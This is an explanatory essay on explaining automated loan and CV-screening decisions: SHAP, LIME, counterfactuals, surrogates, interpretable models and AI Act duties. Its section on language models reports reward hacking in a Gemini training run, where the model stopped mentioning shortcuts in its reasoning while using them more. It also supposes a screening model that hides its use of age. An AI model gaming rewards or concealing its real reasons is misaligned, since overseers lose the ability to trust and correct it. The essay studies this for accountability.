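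Her missed payment causes another problem, because the formula divides by the typical gap from the median, and that gap is zero. Applicants average 0.4 missed payments, so at least 60% of them have none. The lender has to choose a substitute for the zero by hand. If the substitute is very small, removing the missed payment counts as an enormous change and the search will never suggest it, although she needs this counterfactual if the missed payment was recorded by mistake.

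Counterfactuals can expose discrimination but can't rule it out. When *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* restricted race to the two values it has in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The paper also warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different result. An applicant whose explanation mentions only her income therefore can't conclude that her nationality played no part.

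### Ten points or twenty?

Two methods can give answers that seem to conflict, even without errors or awkward settings. Suppose the lender adds a rule to its points formula that people who are both self-employed and renting lose 20 points, while people who are only one of the two lose none. A self-employed tenant who would otherwise have scored 55 now scores 35, and the lender refuses her.

For SHAP, the baseline is an applicant who has an employer and owns his home but is otherwise the same as her. He scores 55. We can change these two details in either order to turn his file into hers.

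| Order | Effect of self-employment | Effect of renting |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment first | 0 | −20 |
| Renting first | −20 | 0 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −10 | −10 |

The two shares add up to 20 points, as they should. But if she reads "renting: −10" as the points she loses by renting, she will expect to score 45 after buying a flat, and to be refused again. She would in fact score 55 and get the loan. Taking a salaried job instead would have the same effect, because either change alone recovers all 20 points.

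Both answers are correct. SHAP divides the score gap between two applicants among the inputs, and because the rule needs both inputs, it splits the penalty equally. The counterfactual describes what happens to the score when one input changes and the rest stay the same. For recourse, she needs the counterfactual. A letter with only the SHAP values could lead her to give up, or to change both her job and her home when changing one would be enough.

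LIME can produce either answer. Suppose its copies are the four possible combinations of job and housing. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each input a coefficient of −10. If each input that differs from her real situation halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are about −13. They approach −20 as the weight of the more distant copies shrinks towards zero. She couldn't tell from the letter which answer she had received.

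The attribution also depends on the baseline. If she is compared with an employed applicant who also rents, her self-employment accounts for all 20 points and renting for none. That fairly explains why she did worse than other tenants, but the letter has to include the comparison used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish such attributions, so that readers learn the assumptions behind them. That information is at least as useful to a refused applicant as to a researcher, though the applicant needs a shorter version.

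### Why the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often come across explanations of the same prediction that disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants described by 20 attributes. The methods generally disagreed more on this credit data than on criminal records with seven attributes. They disagreed about as much for a neural network as for logistic regression, or more. Four of the six methods need a model with gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so these results don't show how often LIME and SHAP would conflict in an ordinary lending department. The researchers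 also asked data scientists how they resolve disagreements. In 86% of the answers, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know.

In later work, Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually pointless to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods calculate different quantities. For example, more computation would not make the self-employed tenant's −10 and −20 converge.

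Some disagreement, however, is simply error. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested the methods on a readable model whose true ranking of inputs was known. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with that ranking, KernelSHAP rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and the reported overlap suggests it found only about six of the ten most important inputs. Part of LIME's shortfall may again come from measuring something different, since it examines how the model behaves near each case, while the ranking covers the whole model. That difference does not explain KernelSHAP's errors with few samples, which a bank can reduce by paying for more computing time.

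A third cause is the model itself. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same method, SHAP, to models that make the same predictions, and finds that the attributions still differ by type of model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a diabetes dataset. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values differed even for a case on which they agreed. Two banks could therefore refuse the same person on the same facts and honestly give her different reasons, since each would be explaining its own model.

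The same paper compares a classifier trained properly on breast cancer data, which reached 96% accuracy, with one trained on random labels, which had nothing to learn. In the example shown, the two sets of SHAP values are hard to tell apart, so a tidy chart of attributions is not evidence that the model works.

### When the explainer has something to lose

A data scientist who finds two conflicting explanations wants to know which is more useful, but a party with an interest in the outcome can choose or shape an explanation to make its decision look favourable. Bordt and colleagues explain that this matters in disputes because the two sides want different things. A developer looking for faults in a model has the same goal as the colleague who explains it to her. A bank does not share the goal of an applicant who suspects discrimination, and it knows that she may use whatever it sends as evidence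 against it. In the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual, with no principled way to choose among them.

They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, and that local post-hoc explanations are either trivial or harmful when interests conflict. Everything above supports the first claim well, but the second goes too far. "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" is either true or false of the bank's model, and a regulator with access to the model can test it. If it is true, it gives the applicant a specific entry to check, which is useful even if the bank had 99 other explanations to choose from. However, she can't infer that the others would have looked as innocuous.

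### What one explanation reveals about other cases

Even if the bank is honest and computes everything exactly, an applicant will want to use the explanation for more than the decision it describes. She wants to know what would happen if she earned a little more, or whether someone like her would be treated the same way. The proof by Günther and colleagues mentioned at the start concerns such inferences, and its details show how far it applies.

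The test behind it compares the models that remain possible before and after she reads the explanation. If F contains every model she considers possible, f is the bank's actual model, x₀ her file and E the explanation, these are

*F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)*

and

*F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)*

The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero chance that, for a random sample of other people, F_explain allows fewer combinations of outputs than F_predict does. An uninformative explanation rules out none of the combinations that the reader previously thought possible for those people.

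An explanation of one decision may reveal nothing about how the model treats other people, which is easiest to see with counterfactuals. Suppose a refused applicant learns that she would have been approved with a balance of $14,000, and knows only that the model is continuous, meaning that its output never jumps. A continuous function can pass through any finite number of points, so some continuous function fits her refusal, the approval at $14,000 and any pattern of outputs for 1,000 other people.

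Her SHAP values can also fail to constrain the model's outputs for other people, even though SHAP averages over many altered files. They depend only on the model's average output and its output for files that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough decision tree can put each of the 1,000 people into a tiny compartment that contains no such files and give them any outputs without changing her SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2ᴷ compartments, so the explanation starts to exclude possibilities only when the sample has too many people for each to get a separate compartment.

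This holds even for some additive models, for which SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly. If the contribution of income can jump from one euro to the next, knowing it at 40,000 euros does not help predict it at 41,000. Collecting explanations from many applicants does not help either, because the proof covers any finite number of explanations.

A counterfactual usually tells the applicant about only one other file, but if the bank guarantees that it is the nearest one, she also learns that every file closer to hers would have been refused. This is informative even for very complicated models. However, the search programs that banks would use in practice look for some nearby file and can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

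The proof assumes tabular data with inputs that vary continuously, so that two people almost never share an exact value. As it stands, it doesn't cover entries such as "renting", which thousands of people share and which are common in loan files. More importantly, the result concerns only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. Hardly any trained model gives every applicant her own tiny region of the input space, and someone who assumes that $14,500 will be enough if $14,000 would have been is probably right about most banks. Günther and his co-authors leave open what people could infer with high probability, and they consider local explanations useful for exploring data or debugging. Their point about high-stakes decisions still holds, because the applicant's confidence rests on an assumption about the model that she can't check from the explanation.

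A similar gap appears when an explanation looks absurd. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised a rejected applicant's chances. This contradicts common sense, and if common sense is right, the model must be making a mistake somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the model may still have assessed her correctly but overrate similar applicants who ask for more. The absurd explanation is therefore a good reason to examine the model, but it isn't enough to overturn her rejection.

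### Saying where an explanation holds

Günther and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank tells her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. They name two assumptions in her savings plan. Monotonicity means that having more than the bank asked for can't hurt, and stability means that small changes in other inputs, such as her age, won't matter. She may also assume that the bank would give people like her the same advice. These assumptions may all hold for a shallow decision tree and fail for a random forest, yet the bank's explanation would read the same in either case. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose are meant to close this gap.

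Their second example is a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease and looks at a chart of SHAP values for age. Each dot is a patient, and the dots rise from left to right, which suggests that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients. For one patient in the paper, the dots for similar patients rose in this way, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only the age in the patient's file.

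This is possible because the prediction is the sum of all the shares, and the chart shows only the share for age. The effect of chest pain during exercise may depend on age in the model, so the share for chest pain changes when age does. If ten more years raise the share for age by 0.2 and lower the other shares by 0.3 in total, the predicted risk falls by 0.1 while the share on the chart rises. The example of the self-employed tenant has the same problem, with renting in place of age.

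The proposed remedy is that whoever provides the explanation must also state where it holds. One sample card, based on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that:

- the advice stays valid if she saves more than that, as long as she doesn't open a checking account
- her housing and any other loans make no difference to the prediction
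- changes in her job or the number of people who depend on her could alter the result
- similar applicants under 26.5 years of age get the same advice

The doctor's card shows the 50 most similar patients and two dotted lines marking the largest and smallest change in the prediction as age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the chart as a risk curve.

The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative once it comes with a region in which it stays valid, and that SHAP values are informative if they are guaranteed to vary little enough within a region. The cards also give the work to the bank, which, unlike the applicant, can query the model as often as it likes. The paper suggests that a provider could supply cards under Article 13 of the AI Act, and that a deployer could use them to build its explanations under Article 86.

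The researchers could read the loan card's valid region directly off the branches of a decision tree. The bank would need another method for a random forest, where no single tree determines the result, or a neural network, which has no branches. The region may also be too small to contain any realistic plan. And the card describes only the model the bank uses today. If the bank retrains it, an applicant who has saved exactly as advised may be refused again, unless the bank has promised to honour the card.

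It is also unclear how applicants would read the cards. The condition about the checking account only limits what the bank can guarantee, but a worried applicant might take it as advice not to have an account at all. The researchers have not yet tested the cards on users, so nobody knows whether the cards prevent more misunderstandings than they cause.

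## How is a whole model explained, and what changes with language models?

An explanation card describes a small region around one applicant. A provider that must document its system, or a bank that is choosing between two systems, needs an account that covers everybody. An interpretable model serves as its own account. The lender's points formula is one example, and a rule list is another. Suppose the lender reads these rules from the top and stops at the first one that fits:

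1. Two or more missed payments: refuse.
2. Income of 45,000 euros or more: approve.
3. Three years or more in the current job: approve.
4. Everyone else: refuse.

The applicant who earns 40,000 euros, has spent two years in her job and missed one payment reaches the last rule. She can see that more income or another year in the job would have got her the loan. She can also see that her missed payment made no difference under this model, although the points formula would have approved her without it.

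Generalised additive models are more flexible. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives their form as

*f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …*

The lender can draw each one-input term as a curve and each two-input term as a heatmap. Scoring systems like the lender's are the simplest members of this family, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). In the points formula, the curves for income and missed payments are straight lines, and the curve for years in the job flattens after three years. The explainable boosting machine, a modern version, learns curves of almost any shape from the data.

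### What an average curve hides

A random forest has no such curves, but the lender can compute something similar, a partial dependence plot. To draw the one for income, its software sets every applicant's income to 20,000 euros, leaves the rest of each file alone, runs all the files through the model and averages the scores. It then does the same for 21,000 euros, and so on. For input j and value v, the height of the curve is

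*PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)*

Here n is the number of applicants and xᵢ,₋ⱼ is applicant i's other inputs. For the points formula, the curve for missed payments would fall by 15 points per missed payment for every applicant.

If a model isn't additive, the curve may not be accurate for any applicant. Suppose half the applicants have a permanent contract and half have a temporary one, and the forest has learned that a second job is a good sign in people with a permanent contract and a bad sign in people with a temporary one.

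| | No second job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent contract | 50 | 60 |
| Temporary contract | 55 | 45 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The second job adds 10 points for half the applicants and takes 10 from the other half, so the average curve is flat. A man with a temporary contract and a second job scores 45, and the lender refuses him. The plot accurately describes the model's average behaviour, but if the lender shows it to him, he will conclude that his second job didn't matter, although he would have scored 55 without that job.

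Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw a separate curve for each applicant instead of the average. Here half the curves would rise and half would fall, which would alert an analyst to the problem. With thousands of applicants, the curves cover one another. Sovrano and colleagues rate ICE above partial dependence at not overlooking relevant inputs, but below it for completeness and stability. They based these ratings on their own judgement, revising a first draft from ChatGPT. Both kinds of plot typically assume that the inputs are independent. The software may therefore score a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the forest's output for such an applicant is unreliable.

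Averaging local explanations doesn't solve the problem either. If each of the four groups in the table contains a quarter of the applicants, SHAP gives the second job a share of +2.5 or −2.5 points in every individual explanation. These shares average zero, which matches the flat curve. Data scientists therefore often ignore the signs and average the sizes, which gives an "importance" of 2.5 points. But taking or giving up a second job changes every applicant's score by 10 points. Each local explanation is correct, but the average no longer shows which effect goes with which contract.

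The lender could keep all the explanations separate, but Günther and colleagues proved that even a large collection of them may reveal nothing about how the model treats the next applicant.

### A simple copy of a complicated model

A surrogate is a simple model that someone trains to imitate a complicated one. The lender runs past applications through its random forest, records the forest's decisions, and trains a small decision tree to predict those decisions instead of the actual repayments. It can then publish the tree as an explanation of the forest. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate g and the model f agree:

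*fidelity = (number of cases with g(x) = f(x)) / n*

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still explain refusals badly. If the lender approves 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. A surrogate with 95% fidelity still gets 500 people wrong, and all of them could be among the 1,000 whom the lender refused. Half of the refused applicants, who have reason to ask for an explanation, would then get a false one. The lender should at least report fidelity separately for refused applicants.

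It should also report fidelity by group. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, summarises an audit in which Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME-based surrogates on data from finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice. The surrogates matched the model substantially better for some protected groups than for others.

A surrogate can also reproduce a model's decisions using different inputs. Since older applicants tend to have spent longer in their jobs, a tree that splits on age may match most decisions of a forest that never uses age. The lender would then publish evidence of discrimination that doesn't exist. A tree that splits on years in the job could also conceal a forest that does discriminate by age, and its fidelity might be just as high.

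Annex IV requires documentation of a model's data, performance and known limits, which describes the model without attempting to show how it calculates. It might state, for example, that nobody has tested the model on applicants under 21. Such documentation can reveal problems that a readable formula doesn't. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that additive models with very few inputs can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare subpopulations. Someone reading such a short formula could miss the fault, because it lies in what the formula leaves out, but a table of errors by group would show it. The documentation gives a refused 20-year-old a reason to distrust her score, but it doesn't explain why the score was low.

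### The case for using only interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones from the start. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the complicated model everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in places, and the reader can't tell which. Rudin also thinks that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

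*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that it is "unclear that it is ever actually necessary" to use a black box for a high-stakes decision, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Rudin's position therefore depends heavily on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. If none is lost, a bank that uses a black box gives up readability for no benefit to anyone but itself.

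Most studies measure this loss by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair correctly, for instance by giving a borrower who later defaults a higher risk score than one who repays. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A gain of one AUC point, or 0.01, means one more correctly ranked pair in every hundred.

The older evidence is mixed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones on a standard collection of datasets. In credit scoring, though, a 2015 comparison of 41 methods found consistent gains of three to five AUC points for ensembles, which combine many models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that this result has been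 the literature's main reference point for a decade. However, the gains seem to be relative to conventional scorecards, and an explainable boosting machine built today may lose less predictive power.

A 2026 result on heart disease supports Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, an explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a strong ensemble of trees, and 0.8440 for the best comparator. Given pairs of one person with heart disease and one without, the best comparator would rank about one more pair in a thousand correctly. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences below 0.005, and by that standard the interpretable model was no worse than any competitor. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the most accurate competitor needed 19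 minutes on a graphics processor.

Interpretable neural networks have also come close to the performance of black-box models. In *XNNTab* (2025), one such network matched all the black-box baselines on two datasets and performed slightly worse than two tree ensembles on another.

The newest credit results give less support to Rudin's position. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Recent tabular foundation models, which companies and universities have pretrained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, performed best on average. Their advantage was largest on datasets with few past borrowers or few defaults. Simple models used to be strong on small datasets, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes additive models as competitive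 with neural networks particularly on such data. Baesens and colleagues also note that several studies of new interpretable methods found little or no loss of accuracy, and that linear and logistic models remain reference models for regulators and the industry.

A bank could fairly reply to Rudin that three pairs in a hundred are worth a lot of money, and that some of the errors are refusals of people who would have repaid. Those people are worse off with a readable model. But AUC is calculated from the data as recorded, so a benchmark can't measure how many loans a readable formula would have saved by letting an officer notice that a wrong entry had taken 15 points off an applicant's score.

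Another objection is that interpretable models may be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heatmaps learned by common additive models have such irregular contours and sharp local jumps that practitioners can't read them or check them against what they know about the subject. There can also be many heatmaps, since each shows a pair of inputs and 20 inputs form 190 pairs. Koike's alternative restricts every pair to one simple shape, a smooth hill that may be lopsided. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and it approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted pairs. The heatmaps can therefore be made simple with a modest loss of accuracy, if someone chooses to restrict them.

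Chang and colleagues found a different problem. Additive models trained in different ways can be equally accurate and still contradict each other. Even with the same data, one lender's curve might show risk rising with age while another's shows it falling. Each curve would explain its own model perfectly, but at least one would be a poor guide to who repays. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally good models, because a simple one is probably among them. But a lender can also pick the one that looks best to a regulator.

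For decisions based on tables of data, Rudin's argument justifies at least putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. A bank that wants to use one should first build the best interpretable model it can and compare the two on its own borrowers. If the difference is one pair in a thousand, the bank has little excuse for using the black box. If it is four in a hundred, the choice is harder, and a hybrid may help. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes one that extracts effects from decision trees and adds them as terms to a logistic regression, so the result is still a formula.

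A bank uses a tabular foundation model without training it on its own loans. The bank enters a table of past borrowers together with the new applicant's data, and the model returns a probability of default. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the same applicant may get a different score if the bank swaps the table for last year's. This means no fixed formula scores an applicant from their data alone. The developer's documentation can't cover the effect of changing the table, because the bank supplied much of what determines the score.

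### When the model reads CVs

Language models have the same property in a more extreme form. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so a CV-screening tool built on a language model will normally be a high-risk system. Suppose an employer's software sends the model each CV, the job advertisement and an instruction to rate the candidate from 1 to 10. Nothing in the calculation corresponds to the lender's three inputs, and nobody can write it as a short formula. If a recruiter adds "prefer people who can start immediately" to the instruction, the ratings change even though the model stays the same.

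An employer could keep part of the process readable by using the language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and scoring them with a points formula. Rudin's advice would then apply to the scoring. The extraction would remain opaque, but a candidate could check its results against her own work history and qualifications.

If the language model does the rating itself, the provider can test its behaviour from outside. It could take 1,000 CVs, give all of them a typical woman's name, then a typical man's name, and compare the average ratings. This is the partial dependence formula with the name as the input, and it has the same weakness. If a woman's name lowers ratings by a point for engineering jobs and raises them by a point for nursing jobs, the average difference may be zero.

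Unlike a random forest, the language model can also generate an explanation of its own rating. If asked why it gave a candidate a 4, it might answer that she lacks leadership experience. A recruiter might give the same reason, and it may be true of her CV, but it may not be why the model gave her a 4. One can test this by adding a year as team leader to the CV and running the model again. If the rating stays at 4, the missing experience was not enough to explain it.

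Researchers have known for some time that such accounts can leave out what influenced the answer. In a study summarised by Veldanda, Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. The models often gave the stereotypical answer and justified it plausibly without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models depend on the reasoning they write before answering. They found that reliance on this reasoning varies with the task and is often lower in larger models.

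Google published a newer example in October 2026 with its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the safety work on the model. The example concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well in training without doing the task as intended. In one training run, the pressure against shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the model's safety card. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

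Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run after Google had removed this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small, did not involve recruitment and was not part of any production model. Still, the makers of a CV-screening tool have an obvious motive to apply similar pressure. If they penalize the model whenever its reasons mention a candidate's age, the model may stop mentioning age but keep using it.

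A model may also omit things without any such pressure. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a language model can report only a privileged part of its internal processing, while a much larger part runs automatically. If a candidate's name influences her rating through that automatic part, asking the model for an honest account may not reveal that influence.

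Newer models may make the problem worse. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Do models explain themselves equally well to everyone?

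People who get the same result could still get explanations of different quality depending on who they are. Veldanda tested this with five language models and 80 scenarios from hiring, credit, medicine and law, producing 400 pairs of explanations. Within each pair, only a demographic detail differed, usually signalled by a name. Each scenario fixed the outcome in advance, so the models were justifying a decision they hadn't made. The study therefore measures how they explain a refusal, but can't show whether they would have refused or whether their reasons are faithful.

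In the study's main result, the explanations differed significantly between groups on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. This result is weaker than it sounds because Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference within each pair was typically above zero, and an absolute difference can never be negative. Almost any change to a prompt alters the wording of the answer a little, so swapping one white man's name for another's might have produced similar differences, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

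The signed differences, which show which group got more, are more informative. Only four of the 25 that Veldanda reports are statistically significant. Women got explanations that were about 17 words longer than men's and gave a slightly higher number of distinct reasons. Muslim candidates got fewer distinct reasons than Christian candidates, in somewhat more complex language, but this result comes from 40 pairs in only eight scenarios. For racial minorities, the difference in length was about two words and not significant. So the study gives no good evidence that language models consistently write worse explanations for minorities.

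The study does show that the choice of model matters. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words with Qwen3 32B and fewer than 13 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Whatever the cause, an employer would have to explain such a gap to the candidate who got the shorter answer. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because the study capped answers at 512 tokens (word fragments) and then deleted Qwen3's preliminary reasoning, which could have used up most of the allowance.

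Veldanda also instructed two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or complexity. A provider that wants consistent explanations would do better to test for consistency than to rely on such instructions.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, the alternative is to examine its calculation. Interpretability researchers have tried for years to work out what the parts of a neural network do. The smallest convenient part is a neuron, a unit that responds more or less strongly to the text and adds its contribution to a running total that later layers use. For most of that time, interpreting neurons looked hopeless because a single neuron would respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only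 about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as a single job.

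Anthropic published similar findings a month later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in a small Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it contributes the name "John". They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

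This could already be useful for the technical documentation. The provider of a CV-screening tool could look for neurons that respond to signs of a candidate's sex or religion, switch them off and record whether the ratings change. That would test a cause inside the model, which swapping names on CVs can't do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours trained into a model. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A provider could therefore present the results of switching neurons off as additional evidence, but shouldn't rely on them to rule out discrimination, since a rating might depend on sex through neurons the provider overlooked.

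Explaining why a particular candidate got a 4 is much harder, mainly because of the number of neurons involved. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the companion's experiments kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer in the parts of the model chosen for each token, and that the model's predictions got only slightly worse. A CV of 1,000 tokens would still involve 320,000 neuron activations in every layer. Even if each had a clear label, a list of them would not be a reason for rejecting anyone. Someone would have to show how they combined to produce the 4.

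inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that the total number of neurons needed also grows with model size, although the share needed for each token falls. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

So far, the published tests cover things like recalled facts, harmful text and deliberately planted behaviours. Nobody appears to have traced a hiring recommendation from the CV to the rating in this way. A complete account of a large model may not come soon either. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could help AI safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words.

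Access is a more immediate obstacle. Most of this work used open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over. A company that sells CV screening may rent such a model over the internet. The company can change the names on the CVs and compare the ratings, but it can't switch off a neuron, so the laboratory that built the model would have to run any test of its internals.

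## When is an explanation sufficient, and can that be measured?

The AI Act requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent" and explanations to be "clear and meaningful", but gives no way to measure either. In 2024, Nannini reported the lack of standard evaluation frameworks as a known limit of explanation methods. An explanation can be tested for at least four things, and can pass one test but fail another: whether it serves its purpose, whether it has the right technical properties, whether the recipient understands it, and whether it contains a prescribed set of items.

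### Three letters, four tests

Suppose the missed payment in the refused applicant's file is a clerical error, so she should have scored 60 and got the loan. The lender hasn't noticed the error and has drafted three letters to explain the refusal:

- In letter A, it writes that she would have got the loan with an income of 45,000 euros.
- Letter B is a list of SHAP values: +4 for income, 0 for time in the job and −9 for missed payments, compared with an average applicant.
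- In letter C, it writes: "We look at income, time in the job and missed payments, because they help to predict repayment. Statistics on past loans determine the points for each. We refuse everyone below a fixed total."

Letter C follows a list of good practice from the EU's data protection authorities, which *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces. The letter covers the categories of data, why the company considers them, how it builds a profile from them, why the profile is relevant and how it affects the decision.

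| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: can she contest the false entry? | No | Yes | No |
| Technical properties: is it faithful and stable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehension: would she understand it? | Yes | Only partly | Yes |
| Documentation: does it cover the authorities' list? | No | No | Yes |

An affected person needs an explanation mainly to contest the decision, as the Court of Justice reasoned in CK's case. Only letter B shows the applicant that the lender has counted a missed payment against her. After reading letter A, she would try to earn more. Letter C mentions missed payments, but she knows she has none, so she would assume this part of the score had helped her.

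The result would be different if another entry were wrong. If the lender had recorded an income of 40,000 euros for an applicant who earns 46,000, letter A would reveal the mistake but letter B probably wouldn't, because "+4" doesn't show what income the lender used. The lender can't know in advance which entry is wrong, so it would have to test each type of letter on many files. It could plant errors in copies of the files, give people the resulting letters and count how many errors they find. People would probably find more errors with a plain list of the recorded values (40,000 euros, two years, one missed payment) than with any of the three letters. But the list explains nothing, and it wouldn't help someone whose data are correct and who thinks the rule is unfair.

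A loan officer needs an explanation for another purpose, to use the score properly. She can already see the missed payment in the file, so she would benefit more from knowing how much it lowered the score and how many past borrowers with 45 points repaid their loans.

The lender can check the technical properties without involving any recipient. It can confirm letter A by running the file again with an income of 45,000 euros, and the SHAP values for a points formula come out the same every time. Such checks catch false explanations, which the applicant can't detect herself, but they don't help the lender choose among true ones. Stability can also be misleading, because a lender that sends everyone the same sentence has perfectly stable explanations. If a rule approves everyone who earns at least 45,000 euros, a faithful explanation for someone who earns 44,990 has to differ from the one for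 someone who earns 45,000.

To measure comprehension, the lender could ask readers questions with known answers, such as whether a third year in the job would have changed the result. Readers of Letter B might do badly, because many would take the zero to mean that time in the job didn't matter. Somebody also has to decide whose understanding counts. Sovrano and colleagues note that legal explanations may be aimed at an "average" customer, but one of the experts interviewed by State and colleagues doubted that an average user exists.

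Comprehension can't be the only test, because "We refused you because you rent your home" is clear but, for this lender, untrue. The applicant may not always need to understand the explanation herself either, since she could take letter B to a consumer advice centre, where someone might spot the missed payment.

Documentation is the easiest to test, since a clerk can check it against a list. Annex IV of the AI Act provides such a list for the provider's technical documentation. The test's usefulness depends on what the list requires. Letter C covers everything the authorities recommended but is useless to this applicant. If the list had also required the recorded value of every input, the lender would have had to mention the missed payment.

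The purpose test is closest to the law, because both the Court of Justice and recital 171 connect explanations with the exercise of rights. It also costs the most to run, so companies and researchers have good reason to look for a cheaper measure.

### A compliance score for explanation methods

Sovrano and colleagues tried to quantify the technical test. They read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring local explanations after a decision, Article 11 as requiring global explanations before the system is in use, and Articles 13 and 14 as requiring both kinds at both stages. They then identified the technical properties each provision requires.

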